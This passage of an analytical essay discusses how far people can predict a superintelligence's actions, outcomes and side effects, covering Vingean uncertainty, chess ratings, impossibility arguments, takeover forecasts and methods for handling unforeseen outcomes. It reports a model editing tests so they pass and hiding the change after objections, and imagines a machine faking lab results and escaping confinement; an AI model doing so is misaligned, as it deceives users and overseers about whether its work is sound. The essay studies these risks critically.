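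Anthropic's July 2026 research on which of a model's internal representations can be put into words is more relevant to the question. People presumably already have the concept if a representation corresponds to an English phrase, and they may still be able to learn it if there is no such phrase. The concepts that Schut and colleagues extracted from AlphaZero had no names, and the grandmasters seem to have learned at least some of them from examples.

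## Predicting a result without predicting the actions

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that people could not foresee what would happen once there were minds greater than theirs. He first met the difficulty as a writer. He once tried something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. In a passage that Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes, Vinge concluded that the creation of such minds would be a singularity, a point past which "extrapolation breaks down" and people need new models. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, many of them about AI.)

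In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argues that minds greater than ours would create still greater ones, faster each time. These minds might also differ from ours in more than speed. Vinge doubts that a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight, and he thinks "strong superhumanity" would differ from us as deeply as we differ from dogs.

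But Vinge also makes forecasts in the same essay. He expects that nobody could keep such a machine confined and that it would still have uses for automation of about human ability, and he considers human extinction one possible result. If every model of the world failed at that point, he would have no grounds for these forecasts.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks we can predict a result without being able to predict the actions that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines that a friend is driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict whether the friend will turn left or right at any junction, but he can confidently predict that they will reach the airport, even before he gets into the car and without knowing which part of the city they are starting from. He can predict this because he knows that his friend is trying to get to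 the airport and is able to do so.

As an agent gets smarter, people become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*.

### Deep Blue and its random twin

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves in their heads, because anyone who could do that could have played as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. But they knew it would try to win.

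A thought experiment on Arbital shows what this knowledge adds. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, and before each of its moves you write down a probability for each legal move. You might give a rook move 60 per cent, a pawn move 30 per cent, and split the rest among the others. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its move at random, using those same probabilities. Your forecast for RandomBlue's next move would therefore be the same as your forecast for Deep Blue's in every position.

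Your forecasts for the whole game would be very different. Suppose you give a 2 per cent chance to a queen sacrifice that looks terrible. You expect Deep Blue to play it only if it has found that the sacrifice works, but RandomBlue will play it one time in 50 regardless. If moves that really are terrible have a combined chance of 2 per cent on every turn, RandomBlue will play at least one of them in about 55 per cent of 40-move games (1 − 0.98⁴⁰).

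You would also draw opposite conclusions from the same surprising move, depending on which program made it. Deep Blue estimates how good each legal move is and picks the one with the highest estimate. If it makes a move you thought very unlikely, it must have rated that move above all the others, including the one you expected. The most likely explanation is that the move is much better than it looks, so you should expect to lose by more, or sooner. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you learn only that the random draw picked a move you had good reason to think was bad, and you should expect to win sooner.

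People can hold identical forecasts for every move and different forecasts for the game only because they can't calculate every continuation, so they rely on something they know about how Deep Blue selects its moves. With unlimited time, they would work through every continuation, find out whether the sacrifice worked, and stop giving it a 2 per cent chance.

### The example in numbers

Chess ratings make the contrast between predicting moves and predicting results more exact. If one player's Elo rating is *D* points higher than another's, the standard formula for the stronger player's expected score is:

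*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a 700-point advantage, 10^(−1.75) is about 0.018, so *E* is about 0.98. The stronger player might, for example, win 96 of every 100 games and draw the other four.

Suppose a spectator has a 50 per cent chance of guessing each of the stronger player's 40 moves. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting them all right is (1/2)^40, or about one in a trillion. Even a spectator who was right 90 per cent of the time would predict all 40 in about one game in 70.

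This contrast is partly trivial, because a game has only three possible results and an enormous number of possible sequences of moves. But the spectator's confidence comes from the difference in ratings. If the players had equal ratings, their expected scores would be 0.5 each, and the spectator would have no idea who was going to win. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell their moves apart, so he would guess the same move for either of them in any position. His belief that Kasparov is better amounts to a prediction that the game will end in one of the many positions that are wins for Kasparov.

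Ratings also require past games, so a machine that has never attempted anything like its current task has no rating to put in the formula.

### Coins, pinballs and thermostats

Many processes that involve no intelligence have unpredictable steps but a predictable result. A commenter in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a thousand coin tosses. Nobody can predict each toss, but the chance that between 45 and 55 per cent will be heads is more than 99.8 per cent. Another reader mentions pinball, where the ball's path is very hard to calculate but the ball nearly always ends up in the hole at the bottom.

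With the coin, though, the forecast for the total follows from the even chance of heads on each toss. RandomBlue shows that the forecast for Deep Blue's game doesn't follow from forecasts of its moves in the same way.

Systems that pursue goals also respond to obstacles differently from systems that don't. If you close a road on the way to the airport, the driver takes another road there, whereas a pinball just stops somewhere else if you block the hole. A chess player will also give up a queen to win, but water won't flow uphill for a while to flow further down later.

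This doesn't require much intelligence either. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compares the driver to a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the room's temperature next Tuesday without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat responds to the difference between the measured and set temperatures, so its actions vary while the result stays roughly constant. The comparison makes Vingean uncertainty seem much less mysterious. It also suggests what could go wrong. A thermostat won't keep a room at 20°C if someone has set it to 15°C, if its sensor is broken, or if all the windows are open in January.

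### What the inference needs

To predict an outcome in this way, a forecaster has to know three things:

- what the agent is trying to bring about
- that the agent is good at this kind of task in this setting
- that nothing stronger is working against it.

Predicting a result without predicting the actions requires knowing the goal. In one variant of chess, a player wins by losing all their pieces. A spectator who mistook it for ordinary chess would predict the wrong result, and would be more certain to be wrong if the player was good. Developers can make a similar mistake when they know which behaviour they rewarded in training but not what the system learned to pursue. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Users asked Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write a program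 and gave it tests the program had to pass. Sometimes the model edited the tests to make them easier. When users objected, it apologised, then edited the tests again and hid the change better. Users could therefore have correctly predicted that the tests would pass and still been wrong to expect a working program.

Arbital suggests inferring an agent's unknown goal from its record. If one short description fits the results of everything the agent has done so far, it may describe the agent's goal, and people can predict that later results will fit it too. But the same record usually fits several goals. A driver who has taken you to the airport ten times may want to help you catch flights or may be visiting someone who works there, and your forecast for the day the airport closes depends on which goal you infer.

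People can sometimes predict part of what an agent will do without knowing its goal. Arbital gives the example of finding a giant alien machine that contains superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for, because energy is useful for almost any purpose.

Bostrom thinks people could know much more than this. In a reply to Vinge, quoted in *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019), he argues that people will create the first superintelligences and so may be able to influence their values. A superintelligence would have the technology to make the world conform to its values, so anyone who knew those values would know roughly what the world would look like. This is a good argument if people can give a machine the values they intend, which Soares doubts.

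Even a long record of winning may not be enough to establish a program's competence. KataGo, the Go program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professional moves, is far stronger than any human. But from 2022, researchers trained another program specifically to beat it, and that program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by a trick rather than by playing well. It got KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo didn't detect the danger until it was too late. In 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the same trick to win 14 games out of 15 without a computer's help during play, although he would have had almost no chance based on ratings.

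Such weaknesses also affect what people should conclude from a surprising move. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote about AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol after the program had won two games, focusing on how it seemed to play games that looked even to human players but that it eventually won. He later added a note that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated this. In that game, Lee made a brilliant move that AlphaGo had not expected, and AlphaGo replied with several strange moves that turned out to be bad. A spectator who assumed that a strong program's strange moves must be good would have become more confident in AlphaGo while it was losing.

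Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, give a general reason to expect such failures. They argue that intelligence is the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and that no single number can sum it up. Because AI systems work very differently from human minds, their strengths and weaknesses will form unfamiliar patterns. Even within one domain, a system may combine superhuman insight with mistakes few people would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, as some image classifiers do. They add that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove a system is unintelligent, since people fall for optical illusions too.

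A superintelligence by definition outperforms people in virtually all domains, but people would have to infer from tests that a particular machine meets that definition. KataGo's developers had tested it in a vast number of games. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that a system with very uneven abilities is much more likely than one that is better than people at nearly everything.

Predicting a result from an agent's goal and skill also requires knowing how strong its opponents are. Kasparov could be relied on to beat a lesser grandmaster, but he lost his 1997 match with Deep Blue because, with the same goal and skill, he faced a better opponent. If two superintelligences wanted incompatible things, people couldn't predict which would succeed just from knowing that both were brilliant.

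The task can also prevent success. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a perfect player can only draw at noughts and crosses against a person who knows the game. More intelligence doesn't help there because people already know the best moves.

### What the goal leaves out

Knowing that White is the stronger player helps you predict that White will win, but it hardly helps you predict whether White's queen will survive. This is a serious limitation of this kind of forecast, and it is easy to miss in chess because only the result matters. A player who wins after giving up a queen and both rooks has won as completely as one who loses nothing.

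Outside games, people care about many things that aren't part of an agent's goal. The driver might get you to the airport by breaking the speed limit or driving across somebody's lawn. If a hospital asks a machine to cut waiting times, the machine might reorganise the operating theatres, or it might discourage sick people from joining the list. Both would achieve the goal, so the hospital could confidently predict that waiting times will fall without knowing which the machine will do. Yampolskiy says that every desirable state of the world can be reached by infinitely many paths, and that the great majority of these are unsafe. He doesn't show that a capable agent would be likely to take an unsafe path, but he is right that predicting the result doesn't rule it out.

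A cleverer driver should know more routes that avoid the lawn, but it would also know more routes that cross it. Which route it takes depends on its goals, in particular whether it minds damaging lawns, and we can't infer that from its driving skill.

Some side effects are predictable because nearly every good way of reaching the goal produces them. If a friend drives you to the airport, the car will use fuel whatever route they take. Other side effects are predictable because the agent cares about them. If your friend wants you to catch your flight without anyone getting hurt, and drives well enough to manage both, you can predict both. To predict any other side effect, people need to know something about the path the agent will take, and they can ask only about the side effects they think of.

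### Ruling things out

People can also predict some things about a superintelligence without knowing its goals or competence, by working out what it can't do. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks it ridiculous to say that nobody could make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI. Nielsen says people could at least exclude some possibilities, starting with those that break the laws of physics. Light takes at least three minutes to travel from Earth to Mars. If no signal can travel faster than light, no machine on Earth can affect Mars sooner than that, whatever method it uses.

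Such exclusions need careful wording. In one example Yampolskiy quotes, even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons, but whether an atom is lead or gold depends on the number of protons in its nucleus. Soares points out in Clearer Thinking that people can now turn lead into gold with a nuclear reactor. A medieval chemist who understood all of chemistry could have correctly ruled out doing this with chemical reagents, but would have been wrong to rule out doing it at all.

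Physics also limits what anyone can predict. AI Impacts, a research organisation, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom, and each bounce magnifies the error, so no intelligence could predict the ball's motion for more than 12 bounces. For example, if the error starts at a ten-billionth of a metre and each bounce multiplies it by five, after 12 bounces it would be about 2.4 centimetres, nearly the width of the ball.

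Limits on what a superintelligence could foresee wouldn't necessarily limit what it could achieve. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* includes the argument that, because of limits on prediction, extra intelligence is of little benefit past a certain point. That may be true of an agent that has to make its whole plan in advance, but an agent that can correct its course needs to predict only as far as its next correction. A good pinball player can't predict 12 bounces but still keeps the ball in play with the flippers, and a thermostat controls a room's temperature without forecasting the weather.

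People may be wrong about the laws these forecasts depend on. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that nobody in the tenth century could have anticipated the methods of the twentieth, and that we have no special reason to think ours is the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. Lord Kelvin's mistake about the stars is an example. But some laws have survived far more testing than others, and a forecast can rely on those. Predicting that no machine will send a signal faster than light is much safer than predicting that no machine will cure a particular cancer.

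A greater weakness is that physical laws permit most of what people worry about. An engineered virus or a financial crash would break no law of physics. Ruling out what physics forbids gives some of the most reliable predictions about a superintelligence, but relatively few of them help a person decide whether to let it act.

### Two impossibility arguments

Yampolskiy claims to prove that a superintelligence would be unpredictable. His argument goes:

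1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person could make the same decisions.
3. So that person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.

He uses "unpredictability" to mean that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. He accepts that people may predict its actions better than chance and may be able to predict the overall outcome. So even if the proof is sound, it doesn't conflict with Vingean uncertainty, which already includes the claim that people can't predict the actions.

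The step from 2 to 3 is also doubtful, because a person can get predictions without working them out. If a superintelligence announced each of its actions a day in advance and always followed through, a child could predict everything it did. The child could also make the same decisions by copying them, without being any smarter. The argument works only for people who have to find the actions by their own thinking. It doesn't rule out people learning a plan before the machine carries it out, though whether they could tell that the plan would succeed is a separate question.

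Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability means AI can never be 100 per cent safe, although people can still make it safer. But safety doesn't always depend on predicting actions. Nobody can predict which floors a lift will visit tomorrow, but its designer can know that it won't move while its doors are open, because that is true of all the lift's possible actions.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that if some programs have a certain behavior, such as printing the number 42 at some point, and others don't, then no single procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behavior.

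The proof uses the fact that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops (the halting problem). For any program, we can build a new one that runs the original with its printing turned off and then prints 42. The new program prints 42 if and only if the original stops. So a procedure that could always tell whether a program prints 42 could also always tell whether a program stops, which is impossible.

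The theorem limits what a general procedure can do, but people can still know a great deal about a particular program. Anyone can see, for example, that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will never print 42. This program is a counterexample to a claim Yampolskiy quotes, that because of such results nobody can ensure that an algorithm has certain properties without running it. Running a program also may not settle whether it will print 42, since one that has run for a year without doing so might print it tomorrow.

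Developers don't have to deal with every possible program. They can build one whose important properties they can prove, as the designers of some aircraft and railway software do. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky and a colleague as saying that people may be able to choose between consequences by choosing between designs. Rice's theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can do this for a superintelligence. Present AI systems are a long way from it, but mainly because developers train them without designing their inner workings, not because of the theorem.

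Yampolskiy also mentions Stephen Wolfram's claim that the only way to find out what some complex programs do is to run them. He reports a contrasting finding by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. They found that some automata that nobody can predict in detail are predictable on a larger scale, when each block of cells is treated as a single cell. Similarly, people can predict a gas's pressure without following any of its molecules.

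### A forecast with an end and no path

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods. They are much less definite about how it would happen. When the interviewer on Clearer Thinking asked what the last weeks would look like, Soares said he couldn't predict that. He explained that if a six-year-old plays chess against Magnus Carlsen, it is easy to predict that Carlsen will win but much harder to predict what the board will look like just before he does.

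In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that a book with such a title should be full of evidence for its claim, but isn't. They also think that no observation could refute the story, as their own title suggests. All three work at Mechanize, an AI company, and say that critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world. Their stake in the answer is a reason to check their arguments, but not to dismiss them.

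Soares had already replied to a similar charge on Clearer Thinking, a month before their essay appeared. He imagines a country that tests a candidate for dictator by letting him run a small village for a week. The candidate behaves well. Someone who fears he will become a despot says this proves very little, because a despot would also behave well for that week. Soares says this person's theory isn't empty, but the test can't distinguish it from the alternative, and a safe test that can isn't always available.

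He adds that some evidence favours his view, such as the model that cheated on its programming tests and then hid the cheating. He also thinks the burden of proof should fall on the people racing to build machines smarter than themselves.

The forecast would be proved wrong if somebody built a superintelligence by present methods and people were still thriving a century later. But nobody can run that test without risking the outcome it predicts, and if the forecast came true, nobody would be left to record it. The forecast also has no date. Soares says he could tell a story in which there are less than two years left or one in which there are 12. Vinge, by contrast, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so people will soon know whether his timing was right.

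The comparison with Carlsen supports the forecast less than it seems to. We know that Carlsen is trying to win, and thousands of games show how good he is at it. Soares says that nobody knows what a superintelligence would be trying to do, because training would give it strange drives that its developers never intended. So he is predicting a side effect of almost any goal, rather than success at a known one, and he compares us to ants under a skyscraper. He argues that more energy and more computers would help with nearly all goals, and that a machine that kept building would eventually leave no room for people.

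So the forecast depends on whether nearly every goal such a machine might have would lead it to take over the resources people need. The interviewer objects that humans often decide they have enough. Soares replies that people who have had enough of one thing usually go on to pursue another, and that many who seem unambitious would ask for a lot if they met a genie. He says companies could build a lazy AI, but it wouldn't be profitable. These arguments are reasonable, but they are about motives and markets, and Carlsen's results are not evidence for them.

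Some of Soares's premises can be tested before anyone builds a superintelligence. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that training tends to produce unintended goals, and that testers would have a 90 per cent chance of catching models cheating and hiding it if it does, but only a 50 per cent chance if it doesn't. Catching them should then raise your confidence in unintended goals to about 64 per cent, while failing to catch any should have lowered it to about 17 per cent. Soares can treat the cheating as evidence for his view only if he accepts that its absence would have counted against him, in which case at least this part of his argument is open to refutation.

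People can also assess a forecast they can't test directly by looking at the forecaster's record. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reports that its author read Yudkowsky's old papers, blog posts and mailing-list discussions and came away thinking his record was worse than expected. The author says some dramatic and confident belief about technology seems to have guided Yudkowsky at each stage of his career. This is a reason to give his confidence less weight, but it doesn't identify a mistake in the argument about resources.

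Even people who accept the forecast need to know something about how it would come true. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, argues that slightly different stories about how AI might take over call for different research and policies. If the danger is a sudden leap in ability, there may be nothing to observe before it is too late, so governments would have to act in advance. If the machines would first need years to build factories and power stations, people could watch for the construction and intervene.

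## Reasoning about outcomes no one has thought of

People can ask whether a plan has a particular side effect only if they think of that side effect. Suppose a superintelligence proposes to release a bacterium that eats plastic in the sea. Biologists might consider whether it could infect fish and decide that this is very unlikely. But it might never occur to anyone that the bacterium could also eat the plastic around undersea cables, so people would have no opinion about that risk. Economists and philosophers use the term *unawareness* for not having thought of a possibility.

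Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count a person as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in her decision without more evidence or thought. She may be unaware of it because she is absent-minded or because she lacks the concept. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, for example, some people thought importing coal was a viable alternative. One of the best reasons to choose hydropower was that it does much less damage to the climate, but nobody making the decision knew that.

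Cognitive closure would be the extreme case of unawareness, in which no amount of thought could bring the possibility to mind. But people can also be unaware of outcomes that are easy to understand. Anyone can understand what a broken cable is, even if nobody can follow the biology that led to the break.

### Why expected value leaves them out

The usual way to evaluate a risky plan is to list its possible outcomes, give each a probability and a value, multiply the two and add up the results. For the bacterium, the list might be:

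| Outcome | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| It clears most of the plastic | 0.5 | 100 |
| It clears a little of the plastic | 0.3 | 20 |
| It dies out | 0.2 | 0 |

The expected value is 50 + 6 + 0 = 56. If leaving the plastic where it is counts as zero, people should release the bacterium.

This method works well for outcomes that people think are unlikely. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 would reduce the total by about 1. But an outcome that isn't on the list contributes nothing, however likely or terrible it is. The listed probabilities already add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that the list is complete. If the bacterium really had a 20 per cent chance of destroying cables, with a loss of 1,000, the expected value would be about −155, and no one could tell this from the original calculation.

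Steele and Stefánsson give a simplified historical example. In the 1920s, Australians released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus. A conservationist might have considered only whether the moth would eat the cactus, and missed the possibility that it would eat native plants as well. The moth destroyed the cactus and the release turned out well, but a conservationist who had overlooked the risk to native plants would have been lucky. Some similar releases in Australia went badly.

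### Something not on the list

The obvious repair is to add a line to the table for "something not on this list", which philosophers call a *catch-all*. If the catch-all has probability *q* and value *v*, and the other probabilities shrink in proportion to make room for it, the expected value of releasing the bacterium becomes:

(1 − *q*) × 56 + *q* × *v*

With *q* at 5 per cent, the release is worthwhile unless *v* is worse than about −1,060. With *q* at 20 per cent, the threshold is −224. So the decision could depend almost entirely on two numbers that are very hard to estimate. To find *q*, people would need to know how likely they are to have missed something. To find *v*, they would need to average the values of outcomes they can't describe.

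Steele and Stefánsson also doubt that a person can make sense of a catch-all that covers every other way the world might be, since she would need some grasp of all the possibilities to know what was left over. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever she suspects she has left out. The philosopher Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects the charge that catch-alls are defective and argues that standard probability theory can handle growing awareness. The modest catch-all is probably enough for practical decisions, because a person can worry that she has missed something without having a theory of everything she might have missed.

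People already make decisions that allow for outcomes they haven't thought of. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people go to film festivals partly for the chance of discovering a genre they have never heard of, and they can still compare going with staying at home. Their more serious example is solar geoengineering, which would cool the earth by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. A policymaker might favour it under every possibility she can name and still refuse, because she thinks the possibilities she can't name are too dangerous. If a catch-all outcome covers those unnamed possibilities, her refusal is consistent with maximising expected value.

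*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) shows how someone's choices could reveal the value she puts on the catch-all. Their example is two drugs for the same condition, one established and one newly approved. Each may succeed, fail, or do something nobody has thought of, such as cause an unknown side effect years later. Karni and Vierø give this third result a "utility of the unknown", which is lower for people who fear the unknown and higher for people who find it exciting. This utility may help predict which drug a patient will choose. But it measures her attitude, and two patients with the same information could have opposite attitudes, so neither can use it to judge how dangerous the new drug is.

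Experience gives some guidance about when *q* should be high. Steele and Stefánsson suggest expecting surprises in situations that are new, very complex, or similar to ones where people have missed something before. A superintelligence's plan could easily be all three, so it should get a larger catch-all than a plan to build another bridge of a familiar design, though it is hard to say how much larger.

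People can also make the catch-all smaller by describing outcomes more broadly. "Nobody dies", "1 to 1,000 people die" and "more than 1,000 people die" cover every possible death toll, and nobody has to imagine the causes. Steele and Stefánsson interpret scenario planning, in which planners combine extreme values of a few key factors, as an attempt at this kind of coverage. Later discoveries should then only add detail to possibilities already on the list. This is a sensible precaution when nobody understands the method. But people still have to think of counting deaths, and estimating a probability for each outcome is difficult without knowing what might cause the deaths.

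### When somebody thinks of a new possibility

Suppose an engineer now mentions the cables. People need to give this outcome some probability, and they have to take it from the outcomes already on the list.

Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for doing this, which is to keep the ratios between the old possibilities the same. The name comes from a comparison with ordinary Bayesian learning. If people learned that the bacterium would not die out, they would delete that line and scale up the other two from 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.625 and 0.375, which keeps the ratio at five to three. Reverse Bayesianism applies the same idea when the list gets longer. If the new outcome takes 0.2, the old ones have to share the remaining 0.8, so each is multiplied by 0.8:

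| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| It clears most of the plastic, and cables survive | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| It clears a little of the plastic | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| It dies out | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| It clears most of the plastic and destroys cables | – | 0.2 |

The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new outcome should get. Karni and Vierø derive it from assumptions about rational choice, mainly that thinking of something new shouldn't change what you would prefer if one of the old possibilities were true. That assumption sounds reasonable, since the engineer's remark about cables seems to have no bearing on whether the bacterium will die out.

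Sometimes, though, a new possibility is relevant to the old ones. In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson imagine that your partner says she has to work late, and then you see her go into your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. You hadn't thought of this, and it makes an affair much less likely relative to friendship, so the old ratio should change. Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the rule holds only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the old ones being compared.

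A superintelligence's plan could easily produce a case like this. If the estimates for the bacterium came from laboratory results that the machine reported, and people then realised that it could have faked the results, they would have no reason to keep the ratio of five to three to two.

Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives a pair of cases that cause a deeper problem. In one, you are staying in a flat where Bob lives with his landlord, and you hear somebody singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the other case, somebody is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you assume that the tails side shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. If the new possibility gets 0.2 in each case, the sensible results are:

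| Case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The shower | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 |
| The coin | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |

The possibility of a new tenant lowers the probability of both old possibilities, but the possibility of Stonehenge lowers only the probability of the lion, because a different picture on the tails side doesn't make a fair coin more likely to land tails. Yet the two cases have the same formal structure, since "Bob" is one way for the singer to be a tenant, just as "lion" is one way for the coin to land tails. So no rule that depends only on the structure and the old probabilities can get both cases right.

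The bacterium might be like the coin. Suppose experiments had shown that it had a 50 per cent chance of thriving in the sea. It would destroy cables only if it thrived, so the 0.2 for that outcome should come entirely from the first line, leaving probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism would instead raise its chance of thriving from 50 to 60 per cent, only because someone had thought of another thing it could eat.

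In *Awareness revision and belief extension*, Roussos (2024) replies to Mahtani by splitting the process into two stages, first revising the set of possibilities and then extending one's beliefs to cover it. He argues that philosophers need a theory of the first stage before they can state a rule like Karni and Vierø's for the second. This seems right, but it helps less when nobody understands the method. To see that the cables belong with the coin, people have to know that the damage and the clean-up would have the same cause. If they don't know how a plan works, they may be unable to tell which old outcome a new one is a version of.

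Mahtani's own explanation is that people often have attitudes towards possibilities they aren't consciously considering. If you had never visited Bob before, you would be only mildly surprised to find another tenant, but if you were a close friend of his and the landlord's, you would be astonished. She thinks these background attitudes determine how your probabilities should change. She doesn't claim that her explanation covers radically new concepts, which are where a superintelligence would be most likely to surprise people.

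Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) have since generalised the original theory so that a discovery can rule out some of the old possibilities. But there is still no agreed replacement. Pettigrew writes in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* that philosophers have a well-developed account of how to respond to new evidence but no satisfactory account for new possibilities.

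This difference hardly matters for some decisions. If destroying the cables would be a loss of 1,000, the expected value of releasing the bacterium is about −155 by reverse Bayesianism and −164 if the 0.2 comes only from the first line. Either way, the decision changes once the engineer thinks of the cables, and people shouldn't release the bacterium.

### Estimating how often something new will turn up

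People can sometimes estimate the chance of a surprise without knowing what it will be. They do this with the Good-Turing estimate. Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

Suppose testers have recorded 200 side effects of a machine's actions and sorted them into kinds. If 12 of the 200 belong to kinds that appear only once in the records, the estimated chance that the next side effect will be of an unseen kind is:

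12 / 200 = 0.06, or 6 per cent

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why this works. A side effect taken out of the records would surprise someone who had seen only the other 199 if it were the only one of its kind. Checking each of the 200 this way gives 12 surprises, so about 6 per cent of side effects seem to be surprises at this stage of testing.

The estimate is rough, because with so few cases there could easily have been eight or 16 by chance, which would give 4 or 8 per cent. It also doesn't measure how serious a side effect would be, and the next new one might be as minor as a misspelt email or as serious as a poisoned river.

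Böhme's *STADS* (2018) uses the Good-Turing estimate to judge how likely it is that software still contains undiscovered errors after testing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to AI in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Developers would like to keep testing until the probability of an unseen kind of failure is low enough. But if they check the estimate after every test and stop as soon as it looks good, they will tend to stop when the estimate happens to be too low. Li and colleagues therefore calculate an upper limit on the probability that holds, with a chosen level of confidence, however often developers check it.

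Their basic method assumes that each task is drawn independently from the same fixed range of tasks that users will give the system. Under that assumption, they prove that the chance of an unseen kind of failure can never rise as testing continues. The testers also have to recognise failures and tell whether each is a new kind, which could be difficult if they don't understand what the system is doing.

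The estimate fails for a system whose abilities are growing, because the records come from a system that could do less. Suppose the testers collected their 200 side effects while the machine could only write emails and book meetings, and a new version can also run a chemistry laboratory. If half its work is now in the laboratory, and half the side effects there are of unseen kinds, the chance of a surprise is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 50 = 28 per cent, which the testers could not have predicted from the old records.

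Li and colleagues can allow for a difference between the tasks in testing and the tasks in use if the developers know what the difference is. For example, if laboratory work made up 5 per cent of the tests and will make up half of the real work, they can give the laboratory tests more weight. But they can't do this if none of the tests involved a laboratory.

### Numbers, ranges and suspended judgement

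Good-Turing estimates may help with a fairly stable system, but they give people little guidance when a superintelligence proposes something unprecedented. People still have to decide how to treat the possibility that they have missed something.

One option is to make a best guess anyway, by looking at past releases of new organisms, counting how many had serious effects that nobody had listed beforehand, and adjusting the figure for how unusual this release is. Others can criticise a number, and using one prevents people from ignoring the catch-all in one plan while worrying about it in another. But a guess can seem better founded than it is. If *v* is −1,000, releasing the bacterium is worthwhile when *q* is 5 per cent but not when it is 6 per cent, and it is hard to believe anyone could tell the two probabilities apart.

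Another option is to use *imprecise probabilities*, which are ranges or sets of probabilities instead of single numbers. According to Karni and Vierø, the economist Kochov has shown that, in his model, someone who knows that her picture of the world is incomplete will have a set of probabilities. If she thinks that *q* is between 1 and 20 per cent, the expected value of the release is between about 45 and −155. The range describes what she knows more accurately, but it doesn't settle what she should do. She could judge each plan by the worst figure in its range, but she would then refuse almost anything new, including plans that would probably save many lives.

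The philosopher Adam Elga has a further objection to ranges. Suppose you think the chance of rain tomorrow is anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent. Someone offers you a bet that wins £15 if it rains and loses £10 if it doesn't, and then a second bet that wins £15 if it stays dry and loses £10 if it rains. Each bet looks bad at one end of your range, so you might refuse both, even though taking both would earn you £5 whatever the weather. A defender of ranges can reply that you should consider the two bets together if you know both are coming. That answers this case, but it requires people to plan for choices they may not foresee.

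A person might also suspend judgement and decline to give any probability, or even a range. Philosophers who write about *cluelessness* have given reasons to take this option seriously. Almost anything you do has distant effects that you can't foresee. Holding a door open for a stranger might slightly change when she conceives her next child, and so which child is born, with consequences for centuries. In 2016, Hilary Greaves argued that such cases needn't trouble us, because we have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones, and the possibilities cancel out. She was more worried about cases with serious reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. For example, a charity that saves children's lives may change the size of the future population, and people disagree about whether that would be good or bad.

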